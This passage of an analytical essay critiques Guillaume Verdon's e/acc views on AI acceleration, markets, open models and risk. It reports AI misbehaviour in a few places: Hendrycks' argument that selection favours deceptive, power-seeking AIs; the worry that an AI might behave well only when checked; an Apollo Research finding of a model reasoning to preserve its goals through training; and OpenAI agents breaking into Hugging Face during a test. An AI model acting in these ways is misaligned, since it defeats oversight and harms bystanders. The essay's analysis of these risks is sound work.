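His other answer is hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself true, and he gives a decent example. Warnings about human-level AI made the technology sound immensely powerful. By his account, the heads of AI companies took this as a reason to build it and recruited clever people who were worried about it to help.

Yet whether a fear fulfils itself depends on what frightened people do, and warnings often lead people to prevent the harm. In the 1970s and 1980s, chemists warned that certain refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer began to recover. Verdon illustrates anxiety with a water bottle on the edge of a table. Someone who worries about it will want to act to remove the uncertainty. He means this as a criticism of his opponents, but moving the bottle is a good idea, and the worry helps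 prevent a spill.

### Coherence time

In 2026 Verdon also described his goal as maximising the "coherence time of civilization". In quantum computing, coherence time is how long a quantum bit holds its state before noise destroys it. For a civilisation, it means roughly how long it can keep itself going.

This is a more attractive goal than energy use, but it doesn't automatically favour speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation has a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, so it lasts 1,000 years on average. Advanced AI would cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, raising the average to 10,000 years, but has a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation when it arrives. Building it at once gives an average of 0.9 × 10,000, or 9,000 years. If waiting twenty years would cut the 10% risk to 5%, the average rises to about 9,330 years. If waiting would cut it only to 9%, the average falls to about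 8,940 years, so building at once is better.

Someone who wants a long-lived civilisation has to ask how dangerous AI is and what a delay would achieve. Verdon refuses to quantify the danger, so he can't show that this new goal supports his old policy of accelerating AI.

### Do humans stay?

Verdon told Fridman that people will most likely augment themselves with AI, and that they have already begun to do so with phones. His example of the next step was the Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant that went off the market in early 2025. He also expects AI with no connection to biology to exist alongside augmented people.

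*Notes* is less attached to humans, declaring "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In it, Verdon counts himself as a post-humanist, someone who thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He and Bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots, humans would never have existed. This is true, but it is easier to appreciate as an offshoot than as an ancestral species, which may die out as *Homo erectus* did.

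The interview and the founding notes don't contradict each other, because one gives a forecast and the other a view of what matters. Talking with Hsu, Verdon combines the two. He expects people who stay as they are to lose out gradually, while others alter their genes, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines. He also expects some minds to be purely artificial. He says he is at peace with all of this.

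Hsu asks about people who would reject any future without humans, even a splendid one. Verdon says he understands them, since evolution selects for wanting one's genes to survive, but he asks them to see their own lineage as one competitor among many. As with pain, he treats an explanation of where a preference came from as a reason to discount the preference. The same reasoning could discount the desire for growth, which by his account is also a product of selection.

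Some critics concerned with AI safety conclude that Verdon would accept human extinction as a good outcome. His defenders reply that he values consciousness, so he would consider a future with less of it worse, and that he expects markets to produce AI that has no reason to kill anyone. They also point out that many utilitarians deny that humans have any special status. The defenders are right that he isn't calling for people to be killed. He told Hsu that he wants a symbiosis between people and machines and hopes to avoid a war between them. But he gives humans no claim to a place in the future beyond their ability to compete for one, and it is fair to be alarmed by that.

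### Zombies

It therefore matters a great deal whether the machines would be conscious. If they weren't, a civilisation could fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences and still score very high on the Kardashev scale. *Notes* says there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will have the evolutionary advantage. It treats consciousness as something that appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

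In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. It would find as much energy as its conscious twin, so selection couldn't favour either one. The claim in *Notes* must therefore be about something that changes behaviour, such as a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. That ability may well be useful, but this leaves open whether a machine that has it also feels anything.

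Evolution did produce conscious animals, which is some evidence that consciousness helps, or at least takes little extra in a brain like ours. But evolution also made flight depend on flapping, which aeroplanes don't need. Verdon himself cites AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as intelligence that no human could match by thinking, and hardly anyone supposes that AlphaFold is conscious. By 2026 he was saying that machine consciousness would soon be seriously debated, a more cautious position than the one in *Notes*.

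### Wolves and dogs

Fridman presses Verdon with an argument from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks starts from much the same idea as Verdon, that selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the successful ones spread.

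Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will move faster than those that wait for human approval, so even people who dislike the trend will feel obliged to follow it. This pressure may favor AI systems that replace people, gather power and deceive when it helps them. Animals seldom sacrifice themselves for other species, and Hendrycks sees little reason to expect AIs to do so for humans once the AIs no longer depend on them. He recommends working on the motives of AI systems, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Verdon encourages people by saying that those who hold back will be left behind, but Hendrycks thinks the fear of being left behind is how people lose control.

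Verdon agrees that AI is evolving but says that humans do the selecting. He suggests thinking of a neural network as alive while someone pays to run it. People run the networks that are useful to them, much as they bred wolves into dogs. He adds that people combined with AI are very powerful, and that it isn't clear AI alone would beat the combination.

The comparison with dogs works for AI that people buy and can judge. But people tamed wolves over thousands of years, controlled their food and breeding, and were always smarter than they were. If AI agents come to run companies and choose which other AIs to employ, usefulness to humans will matter only to the extent that humans still control the money. Selection also depends on what people can see. They notice when a dog bites, but a capable AI might behave well only while someone is checking.

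The record of human-computer teams in chess is discouraging. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the person mostly adds mistakes. Horses are a worse precedent, and in the future Hendrycks describes, humans are in their position. People had bred horses for usefulness for millennia, but after tractors and cars took over their work, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

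Verdon replied in July 2026 that his opponents project human motives onto machines. On Manifold he says current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence". They start up with some notes, like the man without memory in the film *Memento*, do a little work and shut down. He accepts that this could change, and warns that people who threaten to destroy machines would then invite conflict.

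Three months later, the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). Without prompting, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its conduct in training would affect later models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

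A model can do this without a memory or a fear of being switched off. Training changes the model's internal settings, which persist after each session ends. Verdon told Hsu that every bit of information is fighting for its existence in the future. On that view, a goal can outlast any single run of the model, so shutting the program down after each task offers little protection.

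## Markets, open access and the danger from AI

Verdon thinks no amount of control could guarantee that AI is safe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that someone who has made it 99.9999% safe can always ask for slightly more safety, and for more surveillance to achieve it. He would rather rely on competition between many companies and models, with none of them strong enough to dominate the rest.

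### Variance

Verdon calls diversity of ideas, firms or governments "variance". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* justifies variance with a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a population's average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates within it.

If two firms are the same size, and one grows at 1% a year and the other at 9%, their average growth rate is 5%. Each firm is 4 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, and the average growth rate therefore rises at first by 0.16 percentage points a year. It rises because the faster firm makes up a growing share of the total, even though neither firm's own growth rate changes. After ten years, the faster firm accounts for 69% of the total, and the average growth rate is about 6.5%. If both firms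 had grown at 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%.

The theorem applies only to lasting differences. If the 9% firm was just lucky, and next year's luck could go to either firm, selection can't be expected to raise the average. Selection also reduces variance. As the faster firm takes over, the average levels off near 9%, and any further rise needs a new firm with a better idea. This supports Verdon's case for constant experiment. On Manifold he compares a free market to many walkers exploring a landscape, and says a central planner, however intelligent, can sample too little of it.

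But harmful practices can spread this way too. Suppose the 9% firm undercuts its rival by dumping its waste in a river. The arithmetic is the same, and the river gets dirtier as the average growth rate rises. Hendrycks has the same worry about companies that get ahead by handing decisions to AI.

Selection also can't work if a trial kills everyone. Hsu raises a version of this objection, telling Verdon that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as possible if the risk of disaster for humans were kept very low. Verdon replies that this is impossible, because disruptive inventions are also rare, extreme events, and suppressing variance removes them too. He gives the example of San Francisco's start-ups, where a few enormous successes pay for all the failures.

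A failed start-up, though, costs its investors no more than they put in, and other founders can learn from it. People also regularly make the trade that Verdon calls impossible. Aircraft designers test strange shapes in wind tunnels before using them in passenger planes, and biologists study dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories. These precautions slow some work and can be badly designed, but they haven't stopped aviation or biology from producing surprises.

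### Concentrated power

Verdon's other objection to central control is that it breaks easily. Here he borrows from quantum error correction, which spreads each piece of information over many quantum bits so that damage to a few of them doesn't destroy it. The idea is easier to see with ordinary bits. Store three copies of a bit and trust the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only when at least two flip, and the chance of that is

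3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Verdon wants power over AI spread out in the same way, because people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". His example is the crisis over OpenAI's board.

How well the analogy works depends on the danger. If the danger is that one company seizes power, three well-matched companies can restrain each other, much as two good copies outvote a bad one. But if one company releases a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus, the two careful companies can't undo the mistake once the virus is out. If each of the three has a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%.

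Error correction also works only if the parts are good enough. Verdon himself says that in quantum computers, adding parts below a certain quality introduces more errors than it removes. If each of the three copies had a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 65% of the time. Verdon describes the method as detecting a fault, predicting how it has spread and correcting it, which requires constant checking. That sounds more like inspecting companies than leaving them alone. A board that can dismiss a chief executive is one such check, even if OpenAI's board used its power badly.

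Verdon most fears a "government backed AI cartel", in which the state and a few large companies have powerful AI and nobody else does. He told Fridman that they might even convince the public that AI had never existed. On Manifold he explains that whoever had much more capable AI could dominate everyone else by modeling them well enough to predict and control them. This is a serious danger, and he is right that history contains many tyrannies and no machine takeovers. But it is no reason to worry less about AI itself, because a system that could subdue a country for its owners would be extremely dangerous if the owners lost control of it.

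Verdon sometimes exaggerates how close the cartel is. He told Fridman that under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, everybody would have to register their GPUs and "big matrices" with the government. The order's main reporting rule for models applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single top-end GPU, doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take over 3,000 years to perform that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

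His remedy is open-source AI that stays "not too far behind" the leading companies, so that students and hobbyists can use and improve it. Extropic's chips are also meant to help by weakening a few suppliers' control of AI hardware. Most so-called open models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model but not necessarily the data and code used to train it.

By Verdon's standard, things have gone fairly well. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best that companies offer to the public, and further behind the strongest models, which the leading companies haven't released. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and the other top open-weight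 models are Chinese too, though Verdon had described variance as America's main advantage over its rivals.

Anyone can download such a model, but running the largest ones takes expensive servers, so openness spreads power less evenly than the picture of a "kid in their mom's basement" suggests. A developer also can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Verdon concedes on Manifold that open source is "not perfect". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, interviewed for Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, weighs the risks of a world where one party controls the most powerful AI against those of a world where many do.

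### Who pays for the harm?

Verdon relies on customers and liability to make AI safe. He told Fridman that companies liable for their products won't buy unreliable AI to put in them. He thinks this will work much better than heavy regulation, which the leading companies would help write in their own favour.

Fridman then reads him four proposals from "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers:

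- **Give independent auditors access to AI labs.** Verdon expects auditing firms to appear by themselves, because customers will want proof that a product is reliable.
- **Spend a third of AI research and development funding on safety.** He finds the figure arbitrary and says companies will spend whatever they need to in order to compete.
- **Require safety measures when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities.** He doesn't answer this directly, and goes on to warn about governments and big companies getting too close.
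- **Make companies liable for foreseeable and preventable harm.** He had just endorsed liability, at least for whoever deploys the system.

It's a pity he skipped the third, because it deals with the hardest case for his view, where a company knows its model is dangerous but could still make money by releasing it.

Customers punish failures that hurt them, so a coding assistant that keeps deleting its users' files won't sell for long. They have much less reason to punish failures that hurt somebody else, and some of them want the harm, like a fraudster who wants an AI that reliably writes convincing lies. Fridman objects that markets also suffer from poor information and bad faith. Verdon answers that this is why people need free speech and free information. But free speech doesn't oblige a company to publish its test results.

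Liability is supposed to make companies care about harm to outsiders, but it works best when they can afford to pay for that harm. Suppose a firm worth $2 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Governments can narrow the gap by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, but that is a form of regulation. Liability also can't work for a disaster that kills everyone, because no one would be left to sue.

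In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins and the penalty is large, other developers will have a strong reason to be more careful, as Verdon would hope.

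But customers had no chance to prevent this, because the agents were in a test, not in a product that somebody could decline to buy. The victim was a bystander, and a rule that makes only deployers liable might not cover such a case. A state government took OpenAI to court four months after the break-in.

### Can anyone calculate p(doom)?

Fridman asks Verdon for his p(doom), the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. Verdon declines to give one. A proper calculation, he says, would have to cover every possible future, and people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution taught them to look out for danger. He also appeals to chaos. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially,

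error after time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast. Errors in weather forecasts, for example, double roughly every two days, so after twenty days they are about a thousand times larger. Anyone who could really predict the future, he adds, would be rich from trading shares.

Chaos rules out detailed forecasts, but some broad ones remain possible. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in New York on a given afternoon next July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January, because the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth and not on today's wind. Verdon says that civilisation is too chaotic to predict and then, in the same answer, that the laws of physics favour growth. If chaos makes p(doom) impossible to estimate, it does the same for the probability of a grander future. His two claims are consistent only if some broad outcomes remain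 predictable despite the chaos, and human extinction might be one of them.

In practice, Verdon does make judgements about the chance of doom. He told Fridman, perhaps reasonably, that a dystopia run by a few people with AI is much more likely than the scenarios he associates with *The Terminator*.

He also asks people who expect doom to set out the chain of events and give a probability for each link. This exposes steps that don't make sense, but it can mislead if it covers only one chain. A chain of five events, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, has only a 3% chance of happening. If there were twenty such chains, independent of one another, the chance of at least one happening would be 47%. Nobody knows how many chains there are, so he is right to distrust precise figures, but that uncertainty doesn't mean the danger is small.

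### One big exponential

Verdon doubts that AI will have a fast takeoff, the very rapid rise in abilities that many people who fear AI expect once it reaches about human level. He expects "just one big exponential", driven by a loop in which successful AI attracts more money, people and intelligence, which produce better AI.

Exponential growth doubles at regular intervals, whereas in the hyperbolic growth that Verdon rejects, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would take only two years. No physical process could complete such a series, but one could get uncomfortably far before something stopped it.

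He also argues that intelligence alone isn't enough. An AI that wanted to build tiny robots would first have to learn how matter behaves at that scale, either from slow experiments or from simulations that take a lot of computing power. Verdon spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and he says it is much harder than people think. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could master nanotechnology within hours. The argument is weaker for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, although they still need time and a great many chips. AI can also do damage without tiny robots, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

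The evidence no longer fits a single steady exponential. In its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Verdon describes this same loop, but here it has made the growth itself faster. Anyone relying on a constant rate now has to explain why it changed. However, one speed-up at one company doesn't amount to a fast takeoff, and progress may continue steadily at the new rate.

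METR's work also bears on Verdon's prediction about auditors. METR, an outside group, did get access to a leading company's internal data without a law requiring it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. So the public learned METR's conclusion but very little of the evidence for it.

Faster growth also weakens the case that open models will keep power balanced. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose capability doubles every year and a rival is six months behind. The rival has about 71% of the leader's capability and keeps that share. If the doubling time falls to six months, the same delay leaves it with 50%,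 and at three months with 25%. Open models could then stay as many months behind as they are today and still become much weaker relative to the leaders.

### Leahy and the two Verdons

In 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted strict limits on developing powerful AI. In the show notes, *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*, Verdon's themes are the familiar ones of growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation and central control. Leahy began with the simpler question of whether any technology should be banned, and the two discussed cases such as the blueprints of an F-16 fighter jet.

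In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer closer to e/acc than to Leahy in practice complains that Verdon bounced around fairly direct questions "for no good reason" before agreeing that some technologies possibly should be banned. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because if the market shouldn't decide about everything, the dispute is about whether some kinds of AI should be banned and who should decide which ones.

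Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the debate, accused Verdon of switching back and forth between a reasonable position and a much stronger one. Mowshowitz thought the picture of the world behind the milder position was remarkably close to his own. When taking that position, Verdon even admitted at one point that growth and free energy weren't the only things he valued in themselves.

Mowshowitz is an opponent, but a similar pattern appears in the Fridman interview. Verdon says he is against "heavy-handed" regulation, which hardly anyone would defend under that name. Yet when Fridman asks about a middle ground between stopping AI and going ahead at full speed, Verdon says the market will exhibit caution. Later he says the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation is always somewhere in the middle, and that he would favour AI safety work if nobody were doing it.

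This ambiguity suits a movement meant as a counterweight, but it doesn't help a legislator, who needs to know which rules Verdon would accept.

### Buterin and d/acc

Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023 as an alternative to e/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. The programme for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) adds "differential" progress, or speeding up some technologies more than others. The fields d/acc covers include protection against biological threats, secure software, better ways for the public to establish what is true, and decentralised AI.

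The idea is that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier. Buterin suggests that geography once had similar effects, and that islands, which are hard to invade, tended to develop freer and more open governments than the steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered. Cleaner indoor air would make defence easier by protecting people from a new virus, whoever had made it, without any authority having to watch every laboratory.

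This partly answers Verdon's claim that nobody can reduce the risk of disaster without suppressing variety. Researchers could keep trying many things while everyone else became harder to hurt. But defence is difficult to tell from attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. It is also unclear what would count as a defence against an AI much more capable than the defenders.

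Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. He debated it with Vitalik Buterin in March 2026, on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Both men fear concentrated power and want capable AI to be widely available. They disagree about how fast AI should develop and whether anyone should try to steer it. Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, according to Coinlive. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He also argued that adding computing power can't speed up progress that takes account of people's individual circumstances. As an example of unbalanced acceleration, he pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others sleep on the streets.

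Verdon argues that slowing down is the wrong response to a world that is changing faster, because a system that stops adapting eventually breaks down. But a four-year delay would hardly stop a civilisation from adapting, and Buterin isn't asking for the permanent halt that Verdon usually argues against. A more practical objection is that the leading companies and countries would have to agree to a delay, and Buterin doubts that humanity can choose the eight-year path. Much of the defensive work in d/acc needs no such agreement. A city can clean the air in its schools, and a company can fix its software, however fast the AI labs decide to move.
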